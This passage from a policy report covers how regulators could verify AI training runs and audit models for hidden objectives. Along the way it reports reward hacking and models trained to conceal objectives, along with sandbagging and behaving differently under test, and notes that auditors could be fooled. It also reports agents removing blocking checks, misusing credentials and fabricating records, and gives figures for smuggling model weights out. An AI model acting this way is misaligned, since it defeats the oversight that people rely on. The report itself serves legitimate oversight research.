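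The developer should tell the regulator the size of the run in confidence. METR's review shows that outsiders can use such information without publishing it. Anthropic told METR privately how the scale and methods of training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Partly because of this information, METR rejected the argument that the older model's good behaviour gave strong assurance about the newer one. The public review includes that conclusion but not the figures.

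Some useful numbers needn't be secret. Redwood asked for the average difference between the rewards from graders that could see the reasoning and those that couldn't, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. If the averages were 7.02 and 7.00 on a ten-point scale and the standard deviation was 2, the result would be 0.01. A company could publish this number without revealing how much it had spent on training.

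The timing of a scan matters most, because a developer who finds the fault during training can repair the environment and go back to a checkpoint from before the damage. After release, people are using the model, and the company may already have trained the next one on its outputs. A sensible rule would require a scan of each environment before its first use and after every change to its grader, with a final scan of the logs before release. Redwood's figure of a couple of person-weeks may be too low for a company with thousands of environments, but even several times that would be a small part of the cost of training a leading model.

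## Proving to outsiders that the declared training run took place

OpenAI found its chain-of-thought breach by searching its own logs with its own software. A rival government, or a regulator that suspects a developer of lying, would have no reason to trust such a search, because the company could leave the offending grader out of the logs. Both need evidence that ties the declared graders, data and settings to the weights of the finished model.

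Training is computation, so an outsider can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. If the outsider starts from the same weights, uses the same data and code, and arrives at the weights the developer saved, the developer probably told the truth about that part of the run. But repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, and no developer wants a rival to see its data. Most of the research is about getting around these two problems.

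### Shavit's scheme, step by step

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme that would let governments check rules on large training runs, including each other's, without seeing the data or the weights. He didn't build or test it. It works like this:

1. An international registry records who owns each specialised AI chip. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of this kind, so officials could count them at the source.
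2. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the piece of the model's weights in its memory. The developer keeps the copy. The firmware records a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the copy.
3. For every run, the developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings, the random seed, the loss function and a series of checkpoints. The inspectors receive only hashes of it.
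4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the registry, look for signs of tampering and collect the recorded hashes. For each one, the developer must produce a transcript of the run that led to those weights.
5. The developer loads the real transcript onto a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside. Software confirms that the transcript matches its hashes, then repeats the training between some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.

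The repeated segment passes if

$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \varepsilon,$$

where $W_{i+k}$ is the developer's checkpoint, $W'_{i+k}$ is the result of repeating $k$ training steps from the previous one, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for rounding. The cluster can then run a program that checks the transcript against the agreed rules and reports only the result.

Each snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on everything that happened earlier in the run, so a developer that trained on a hidden reward would have to invent a different, plausible history that ended in the same numbers. Shavit thinks this would probably be very hard, but he leaves open the problem of finding a check that is both efficient and provably hard to cheat.

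His estimates of the number of inspections are encouraging for large runs. A run of about $10^{25}$ FLOP would keep 314 NVIDIA H100 chips busy for a year. If the developer owns 100,000 of them, a randomly chosen chip has a 0.314 per cent chance of having taken part. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that a participating chip saved one in the past month is about 95 per cent. With 771 inspections over the year, the chance of finding at least one snapshot from the run is

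$$1-(1-0.00314 \times 0.95)^{771} \approx 0.90.$$

Shavit estimates that a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Finding smaller runs would take far more inspections. It would take 2.4 million a year to find a run the size of the one that produced GPT-3 in 2020 among ten million H100s.

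### Testing a transcript without repeating the run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked on the step that Shavit had left open. They define a Proof-of-Training-Data as a protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights. The developer hands over a transcript

$$T = \{D, M, \mathcal{W}\},$$

where $D$ is the data in order, $\mathcal{W}$ is the series of checkpoints and $M$ is everything else needed to repeat the run, including the loss function. A valid protocol must accept an honest transcript with high probability. It must also reject, with high probability, any transcript with false data that a cheat could feasibly construct.

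The transcript includes the loss function, but this definition requires the verifier to catch only false data, which leaves a gap for anyone overseeing training objectives. Shavit's earlier paper defined a broader problem that also covers false settings, and Choi and colleagues say it remains unsolved. Repeating a segment with a falsely declared loss function would normally produce the wrong weights, so replay should expose most such lies. The tests Choi and colleagues propose, which need less compute, aren't designed to detect them.

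Those tests rely on memorisation. Just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. For a passage $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the score is

$$\mathcal{M}(d,W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d.$$

If a developer says that its model trained on a certain batch of articles between checkpoints 6 and 7, the score for those articles should jump at checkpoint 7. It won't if the developer made up the checkpoint or skipped the articles. Choi and colleagues also require the developer to derive the random seed from a hash of the entire dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single document changes both. This prevents a developer from arranging the data to steer the model towards weights chosen in advance.

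In their experiments, the tests exposed invented checkpoints and skipped data. The tests can't find data that the developer added in secret, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to try. Replay can find it, but only in the segments the verifier chooses to replay. When the researchers added 5 per cent more data to one segment, taken from a collection of computer code, the weights moved unusually far, so a verifier would have known which segment to replay. They concede that a modest addition to a few segments could escape detection. This is a serious weakness, because Betley and colleagues needed few examples to change GPT-4o's behaviour.

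### How many segments to replay

If a fraction $f$ of the segments is false and the verifier replays $k$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^k.$$

When the false share $f$ is small, a 95 per cent chance of detecting false records takes about $3/f$ checks. That means 300 replays if $f is 1 per cent, and about 200,000 if it is 15 in a million, as in the hypothetical chain-of-thought case. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 3,200 checks detect false records with 96 per cent probability when 0.1 per cent are false.

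The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula, so checking a large run needn't take more replays than checking a small one. But $f$ depends on how the developer spreads the cheating. Suppose a run has 500 segments and only one is false. Then $f$ is 0.2 per cent and the rule gives 1,500 checks, three times the number of segments. If the verifier never repeats a segment, the chance of finding the false one is $k/500$, so a 95 per cent chance would require replaying 475 of the 500 segments.

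A verifier can do better by focusing on the stages where objectives usually change. For NVIDIA's Ultra, replaying all of the main fine-tuning would take less compute than replaying 1% of the pre-training.

For reinforcement learning, the verifier can also rerun the grader on stored episodes without repeating the training. If a grader takes a minute per episode, 200,000 checks would occupy one computer for about 140 days, or 140 computers for about a day. A large developer could easily provide that much computing. The check requires the grader to be a program that always gives the same score for the same work.

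### Replay by committee, and replay during training

More recently, *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested replay in practice, for a customer that pays another company to fine-tune a model. The customer first publishes the starting model, the data, the loss function and all other settings. The company trains the model and posts hashes of its checkpoints on a blockchain, a shared record that it can't rewrite afterwards. After the hashes are posted, some intervals between checkpoints are chosen at random, and a committee repeats the training for those intervals.

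Different chips round numbers differently, so even honest results won't match exactly. The committee therefore compares gradients, the adjustments to the weights computed from the loss function, and accepts differences up to a limit. Su and colleagues set the limit by repeating honest training on ten kinds of graphics chip. Every crude deviation they tried in an examined interval exceeded the limit, and targeted manipulations small enough to stay within it failed to change the answers they were aimed at. Against a memorisation test based on Choi and colleagues' method, 86 per cent of the targeted manipulations worked. However, Su and colleagues used simplified versions of the rival methods in their comparison.

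False alarms are a problem, especially between governments. When Su and colleagues reused a limit from one dataset on another, it rejected 1.1 per cent of honest intervals. If such errors were independent, a verifier who replayed 300 honest intervals would raise at least one false alarm with probability

$$1-0.989^{300} \approx 0.96.$$

Under a treaty, a mismatch would have to lead to a second replay, ideally on the same type of chip as the original, before anyone made an accusation.

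In the deployment that Su and colleagues recommend, the committee checks 25 of 500 intervals, so it has a 5 per cent chance of checking a single false one. To compensate, the company pays a deposit that it loses if the committee catches it cheating, and in their example a deposit of about $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. That might deter a contractor that wants to save on computing, but a government that wanted a forbidden military model would willingly forfeit a much larger sum. OVIG also shows the training data to the committee and relies on most committee members being honest.

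In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) do the replay during training. A program running beside the training software fingerprints the weights before and after every update, and repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates. An outsider later checks the resulting record, using little computing power. The method catches secretly added data as well as omissions, with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model.

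The weak point of Liu and Sharma's method is its assumption that the developer can't alter the program or copy its secrets, even though the program runs on the developer's own computers. That may be reasonable for their intended use, a public leaderboard of research models, but a national laboratory would be a much more capable opponent. Purely mathematical proofs of training would remove the need for this assumption, but they are slow. Liu and Sharma cite one system that takes a little under a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters.

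| Method | Largest test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit's chip snapshots and transcripts | None | Not measured |
| Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus any replay |
| OVIG, with 5% of intervals replayed | Costs modelled for training 24.9 million parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model | 14.3% more computation |
| Training Witnesses, with 1% of updates replayed | 2 billion parameters on two chips | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

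Ultra is far larger than any of these models, and nobody has shown that the costs would stay the same at that size.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to replay

Pre-training suits replay because the developer can settle all the data before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data, so there is no complete dataset to hash in advance. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning for that reason, and Shavit says it isn't obvious how to extend advance commitments to it. The tests of OVIG and Training Witnesses also left it out, even though most graders are used at this stage.

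A developer could instead record each batch of episodes as the model produces it and immediately publish a hash of the batch. To check the batch, a verifier would need to confirm that the stated checkpoint produced the episodes, that the declared grader gave them their scores, and that the update followed from both. Existing methods can check the update, because by then the episodes and scores are ordinary data.

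Confirming who wrote an episode is harder because of rounding. Two chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get probabilities that differ in the last few digits. During an update, this difference shifts the weights very slightly. When the model is writing, it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and that changes everything after it. If a replay chose a different token once in 10,000 tokens on average, it would reproduce a 10,000-token episode exactly only 37 per cent of the time, because $0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$.

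The verifier can avoid this by feeding in the recorded text and checking whether the model could have chosen each token, given the recorded random seed. Because the check must allow for rounding differences, a cheat keeps some freedom, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate at roughly 0.1 bits per token. They also describe ways to remove these differences. A model's output is already exactly repeatable if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that achieves this for its V4 model with supposedly little loss of speed. The developer would have to log these details, and the verifier would need identical chips or an accurate simulation of them.

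Scores are easy to check when the grader is an ordinary program. When the grader is a language model, the verifier needs its weights, instructions and random seed, and still has to allow for small differences caused by rounding. The grader also comes from an earlier training run. A developer could truthfully declare that it used "reward model 7" after secretly training that model to favour flattery, so proving how one model was trained may require proving how its reward models and teacher models were trained too.

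Outside tools also make a training run harder to replay. If an agent searched the web during training, the pages may have changed by the time of the replay. A program that finished just inside its time limit on the developer's machine may exceed it on the verifier's. The verifier can use the developer's recording of what each tool returned, but then has to trust the recording. For data from outside the data centre, a device on the incoming cable could help by hashing the data on arrival, so that nobody could rewrite it later undetected.

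### Six layers of verification

Devices like this are part of a larger set of proposals in Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 interviews with experts. It deals with work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, and describes six largely independent ways for states to check on one another:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
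|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Chip suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices capture data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions require new hardware around the chips |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total use, and a trusted cluster repeats samples | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
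| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | Hard for other countries to check |

States could start fairly soon with the three layers that rely on people, and only these can directly reveal why a developer chose a reward. For example, an engineer who attended the meeting where managers asked for a grader that kept users talking can report that purpose, which isn't in the weights or the hashes.

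The technical layers are much less mature. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could confirm facts such as that a model used less than a certain amount of compute or that its developer followed a particular training method, without revealing anything else. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also disable the chip. The design would be public so that rival states could examine it. The second processor could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden training, so Petrie and colleagues discuss requiring several states to agree before anyone changes the rules.

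Nobody has built the complete system. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms and concludes that the ones a treaty would need most are the least ready. For chips that measure their own computation, he cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years to get them into enough data centres. A treaty signed in 2026 would therefore have to rely mostly on people, existing records and simple instruments until the 2030s.

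### Using compute to find undeclared runs

Replaying transcripts can't reveal a run if the developer never supplied its transcript. To check for such runs, a verifier can add up the computing time in all the declared transcripts and compare the total with what the chips could have provided.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s. Over 30 days they provide 3 million chip-days of work. The developer's transcripts account for 2.5 million, but the power meters suggest that the chips were busy throughout. An H100 can perform about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations a day. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed, the missing half a million chip-days amount to

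$$(5 \times 10^{5}) \times (8.6 \times 10^{19}) \times 0.4 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is enough for a model above the EU's compute threshold, and the developer would have to explain it.

By the same arithmetic, a 1 per cent error in the power readings could hide 30,000 chip-days of computation, or about $10^{24}$ FLOP. Compute accounting can therefore expose a secret run on the scale of a leading model's pre-training, but not a short fine-tune like Betley and colleagues', which would be smaller than the measurement error.

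Power readings alone also don't show what the chips were doing, since they can't distinguish training from climate simulation. According to Ansari, software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power and network use, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current drawn by a single NVIDIA H200 to check the chip's declared work, including cases where the operator hides training inside work declared as answering users' requests.

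Cankaya and colleagues instead try to stop the results of a secret run from getting out. Their device would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, hash everything that passed, and remove places in network messages where an operator could hide data. They haven't built it yet, but expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The largest remaining leak would be through the model's own answers. In the worst case, an operator with 200,000 chips could hide about 40 million bits a second in slight variations of wording, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

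All these methods assume that the verifier knows where the chips are. When Shavit wrote, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme requires. He would also exempt some chips used for other work until someone finds a reliable way to recognise large-scale training. Even so, current verification is weaker than any of these proposals. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have no independent technical means of verifying the compute figures developers report.

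### A faithful replay of a bad reward

Even if a verifier could use replay to prove exactly which code, data and graders produced a model, that wouldn't show what the code rewards in practice. OpenAI's GPT-2 run with the reversed reward would still pass, because the trusted cluster would load the faulty code, reproduce the reversed sign and arrive at the declared checkpoint. Replaying the training of the boat that circled in the lagoon would likewise reproduce the circling.

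The programs that check a transcript against the rules don't remove this limit. They can test for anything that someone can define precisely, such as the share of training done by reinforcement learning or whether a grader received the model's reasoning, but not whether a grader described as measuring "user satisfaction" actually rewards dependence. Baker and colleagues at RAND likewise say that technical rules in general need a separate analysis to establish whether they achieve the policy's aim.

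Petrie and colleagues suggest that their devices could also run tests on the model and certify the results. But a developer could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust to this "a very difficult open problem". The devices might be able to verify that the developer had not done such training, but the researchers think this would also be very difficult without exposing the developer's secrets. Testing what a model is trying to achieve would be at least as hard, since a developer who can train a model to hide an ability could presumably also train it to hide a goal.

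Secrecy makes loopholes in a grader harder to find. Shavit's cluster protects the developer's secrets by returning little more than a pass or a fail, but finding a loophole requires reading the grader's code and watching what earns a high score. A domestic regulator can combine inspection with a replay of the training run. Its inspectors would read the graders on the developer's premises, search them for faults and record a hash of each approved version. A later replay would then show that the developer had trained the released model with those versions.

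Rival governments are unlikely to give each other's inspectors that much access. They could probably verify a narrow rule first, such as a ban on passing a model's reasoning to its graders, because a program can check compliance without revealing the graders to anyone. An agreement not to train models to deceive people would be much harder to verify, since somebody would have to judge what each reward encourages.

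## Testing a finished model for objectives nobody declared

A model can pursue something other than what its graders reward, as the CoinRun agent did despite a sound reward. Inspectors could therefore read every grader, find no fault, confirm by replay that the developer used those graders, and still approve such a model. Someone has to examine the trained model as well.

Researchers call testing a model for undeclared objectives an alignment audit. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) treats a language model as having an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including ones it never met in training. The objective is hidden if the model generally doesn't disclose it when asked. An audit can show that a model behaves this way and offer evidence about the cause. The definition allows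 a model to have several objectives at once, so finding one doesn't rule out others.

### A model trained to please its graders

To learn whether audits work, Marks and colleagues gave a model an objective and then hid it. They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. In this fiction, reward models overrate recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and mark down answers that advise seeing a doctor. The training had three parts:

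1. The model read machine-written news articles, research abstracts and company memos that reported the errors as real, many of them citing a fictional Oxford study. It now knew about the errors but hardly exploited them.
2. The researchers fine-tuned the model to exploit 47 of the errors, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that simulated a reward model making those 47.
3. They also trained the model to keep quiet. One of the 47 errors was a very low score for any answer admitting that faulty rewards affect a model's behaviour, and the reinforcement learning included attempts to make the model confess.

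The five remaining errors served as a check. The model exploited them too, which it would have had no reason to do if it had only picked up 47 separate habits. It also exploited errors it had just read about. When a news article in the prompt reported that reward models score answers higher if they contain blocks of code, the model put an unnecessary block into an answer about solar panels. It acted on such reports more often when they attributed the preference to reward models than to, say, mathematicians.

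The model had therefore learned the general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. An inspector reading the reward code would have found the 47 errors, but not the other five or the aim behind them all.

### What four blind teams found

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. They had one day to look for anything worrying and up to two more to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. A correct report had to trace the habit to errors in reward models and name more than 90 per cent of those errors.

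Three teams received the weights and samples of the training data: 4.5 million sequences of pre-training text, about 70,000 fine-tuning examples and about 10,000 high-scoring episodes. One pre-training sequence in 10,000 came from the invented documents, so a team choosing sequences at random would have had to read about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, had only black-box access.

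| Team | Access | Route to the objective | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Sparse autoencoder and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Questions to the model only | Never found it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

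A sparse autoencoder is an interpretability tool that splits a network's activations into many "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable subject. A researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour and looked up which features responded. After going through almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about errors in reward models. The training passages that activated it most strongly were the invented documents.

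Team 3 used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model finish it. The team opened the answer with what looked like the model's private note about things it should remember not to mention. Some of the hundreds of completions mentioned reward models and the Oxford study, which gave the team search terms for the data. But the team had found the documents slightly earlier by luck, when it searched for a made-up name that the document-writing model had used too often.

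Team 4 identified less than 15 per cent of the behaviours. They came close to finding the hidden objective, noticing that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But they couldn't rule out that someone had trained each behaviour directly, whereas the other teams could see that the training data contained no examples of some behaviours.

### Which techniques worked

Marks and colleagues, who knew the answer, later tried eight techniques themselves. One result weakens the case for interpretability. They used Team 1's sentence as a query in a semantic search, which looks for text with a similar meaning, and an invented document ranked 20th out of millions. The search used a small, freely available model and did not use the model under audit, so the sparse autoencoder may have added little to what an ordinary search could find. When the researchers started instead from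 an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, the search usually failed and the autoencoder did better.

Among the techniques that only question the model, prefilling was effective even though the model had been trained to resist it. When answers began with Team 3's opening, 16 per cent described a specific habit the model had learned. Asking the model to continue ordinary text about "the assistant", outside the chat format, revealed crucial information in 11.4 per cent of samples. Adding random noise to the activations did so in less than 1 per cent.

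All of these figures depend on the training text stating the objective in plain words, an advantage a real auditor wouldn't have. If a model learned to flatter people from millions of thumbs-up ratings, no document would state that objective. The game also involved only four teams of different sizes, so it can't rank the techniques reliably, and its best-supported finding is that access to training data helps auditors.

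### Hardened targets and automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an Anthropic agent solved the same game in 13 per cent of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent, though the developers had also used the game to improve the agent.

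In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a broader test from 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either evasive answers alone or a method that also penalised confessions. They report that models trained with the penalty confessed on only about 1 to 2 per cent of prompts.

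The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to each model and submit up to ten guesses. With conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best extra tool, which had another model write many openings for the audited model to complete, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded on 51.3 per cent of attempts with the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent with the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

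The type of behaviour mattered too. Ordinary conversation reliably exposed models that flattered users or tried to make them emotionally attached, which would help an inspector of the companion chatbot. But it often missed behaviours that appeared only in particular contexts. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. When it tested a model that faked solutions to impossible coding problems, the sparse autoencoder pointed towards competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

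Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, describe AuditBench as showing that production auditing systems "largely fail" against hardened targets. That goes somewhat beyond what Sheshadri and colleagues tested. Their agent wasn't the one Anthropic uses internally. It succeeded 30.9 per cent of the time using findings from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, but they ran Petri's first version with its standard scenarios, which mostly concern sabotage and match few of the planted behaviours. Although the figures give good reason to doubt how much an auditor can find, they are a poor measure of the tools developers now run before a release.

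### When the auditor games its own reward

Rosu and Wang tried to train a better auditor with reinforcement learning, but the auditor developed the kind of problem it was supposed to find in other models. They first rewarded the auditor, Haiku 4.5, for how concerning its findings looked, as scored by a method derived from Petri. It learned to manufacture alarming findings, often by pressing the target to confess, so it could earn a high score without uncovering a real fault.

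They also tried hiding a behaviour in the target's system prompt and using a simple pass-or-fail reward, so the grader at least had a right answer to check against. The auditor still gamed the reward by stating conclusions that its investigation hadn't established, and its questioning became aggressive and manipulative.

The replacement was a pairwise reward, in which a judge compares two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and gives the better one a higher score. Rosu and Wang found this more robust, but they also had to include targets with nothing planted in them. An auditor that reports a fault every time never raises a false alarm if every target has a fault, but it is wrong half the time if half the targets are clean. An inspector who had tried this no-skill strategy on the original training set-up would have seen the gap immediately.

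Half of the best version's training was of this calibrating kind. That version scored 99.6 on avoiding false alarms and 72.7 on audit quality, where Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, scored 68.0. Its score for the realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus 4.6. It learned to run controlled experiments, varying one circumstance at a time instead of pushing for a confession. Its skills carried over to AuditBench's models, although the models it audited in training had only been following hidden instructions.

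These scores compare auditors with each other but don't measure the share of real faults either would find. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) raises a further concern that an auditor from the same model family as its target may share the target's assumptions. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring at least one auditor built on another company's model.

### Planted objectives and natural ones

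Nearly all of this evidence comes from objectives that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually from many influences, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model.

Planting an objective can also make the auditor's job harder. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined small models in which other researchers had hidden behaviours, and found that the training had damaged many of the models. Across 19 models, one interpretability tool revealed the planted habit more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Some models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" couldn't explain their decisions at all, which left the auditor with less evidence. The success rate on planted objectives could therefore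 be higher or lower than the rate on natural ones.

Audits do find faults that nobody planted. OpenAI gives large amounts of compute to auditing agents that search its models for bad behaviour. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. Nobody knows how many similar faults the agents missed, because there is no list of them to check against.

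### Models that recognise a test

An audit also assumes that a model behaves during the audit as it would in use, but that assumption is getting weaker as models learn to recognise tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within months. Some tests may be impossible to disguise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks testers care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real life, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test.

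Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. The test measured whether agents respected warnings. When the model guessed this, 61.3 per cent of its attempts succeeded, compared with 22.8 per cent when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Presumably it often mistook the warnings for malicious instructions.

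Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured, accurately or not, changed the results a great deal. The match between test and real cases was only approximate. Still, the finding means that an auditor should ask what a model thinks the test is for, since that belief can shift the result in either direction.

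A newer model may change its behaviour when a prompt mentions a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls this result, from a few days' work on one task, very tentative. In other tasks, peralice first assumed that the graders had wrongly accused Fable 5.2, then found that the model had misdescribed its own code.

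Auditors usually check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. But Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model doesn't always state this awareness. Researchers with white-box access can also suppress the activations linked to it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that doing so modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. So the ordinary tests probably understated that model's misbehaviour somewhat, but weren't wildly wrong.

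*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that no finite set of behavioural tests can separate a model with the intended objective from one that behaves well only when it detects a test. More realistic tests help by removing clues that the model is being tested, but testers can never be sure they have removed them all.

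### How much a clean audit should reassure

The following example is illustrative. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. The audit finds such an objective with probability $d$ if there is one, and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time if there isn't. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a hidden objective is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d)+0.9 \times 0.95}.$$

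With $d = 0.222$, the success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, the answer is about 8.3 per cent, so the audit has barely changed the official's estimate.

| Chance that the audit finds a hidden objective | Suspicion after a clean result | Suspicion after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% (AuditBench's hardest models) | 8.3% | 33% |
| 51.3% (AuditBench's easiest models) | 5.4% | 53% |
| 90% (invented) | 1.2% | 67% |

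An alarm changes the estimated probability that a model has an undeclared objective much more than a clean result does. It is also easier to follow up, because investigators can try to reproduce the behaviour that triggered it, while a clean result gives them nothing specific to check.

The borrowed rates are rough. AuditBench counted an audit as successful if any of up to ten guesses was right, which raises the success rate, but it also used a small model as the auditor, which may lower it. If a target recognised the audit and behaved well throughout, $d$ would fall towards zero.

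Repeating an audit lowers the official's suspicion less than independent audits would, because an auditor tends to miss the same thing each time. Five independent clean results at the 22.2 per cent rate would lower it to about 3.9 per cent. In one AuditBench model that was biased against AI regulation, conversation alone revealed the bias in 1 of 16 runs, while one interpretability tool revealed it in 14 and the best questioning tools in 15. An official with money for five audits should therefore pay for five different methods.

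### Using tests alongside inspection

Inspection gives testers something to look for. An inspector who has read that a company rewards its companion chatbot for longer conversations can tell the testers to play lonely users saying goodnight. The testers can then find out whether the reward taught the chatbot to beg users to stay. Without that lead, they might spend a week testing it on politics and computer security.

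Inspectors can also use test results to decide which parts of the training set-up to examine. If a chatbot discourages users from leaving and none of its graders rewards time spent, the inspector should look next at the fine-tuning conversations, the teacher models and the pre-training text. Team 3 did this when it took a phrase from the model's answers and searched the data for it.

Better tools may make such questions quicker to answer. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training one model on large numbers of experiments on another. An overseer could then ask the trained model whether the other has an objective it wouldn't disclose. The answer would come with a short program that a person could run to check it. To check for deliberate underperformance, for example, the program would give a model the same tasks with and without a label announcing a safety test,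 then compare the quality of its work. This is a research plan, and nobody has yet shown that it works for hidden objectives.

A developer should fix a faulty reward even if an audit finds no problem. If the companion company's chatbot never begs during the tests, the company should still remove the reward for extra minutes, because the testers may have missed the begging or the next round of training may teach it. Testing also can't replace the record of what the developer trained for. An auditor who finds that a model tends strongly to agree with users needs that record to tell whether the developer intended it.

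## Deciding whether training may continue and a model may be released

If an inspector finds that a grader rewards cheating, or an auditor finds that a model deceives its users, somebody has to decide whether to repair the grader and continue training, return to an earlier checkpoint, or stop. AI companies made several of these decisions in public in 2026, and OpenAI began to base its own on safety cases.

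### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since written safety cases for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) suggests that AI developers could use them to justify decisions about training as well as release.

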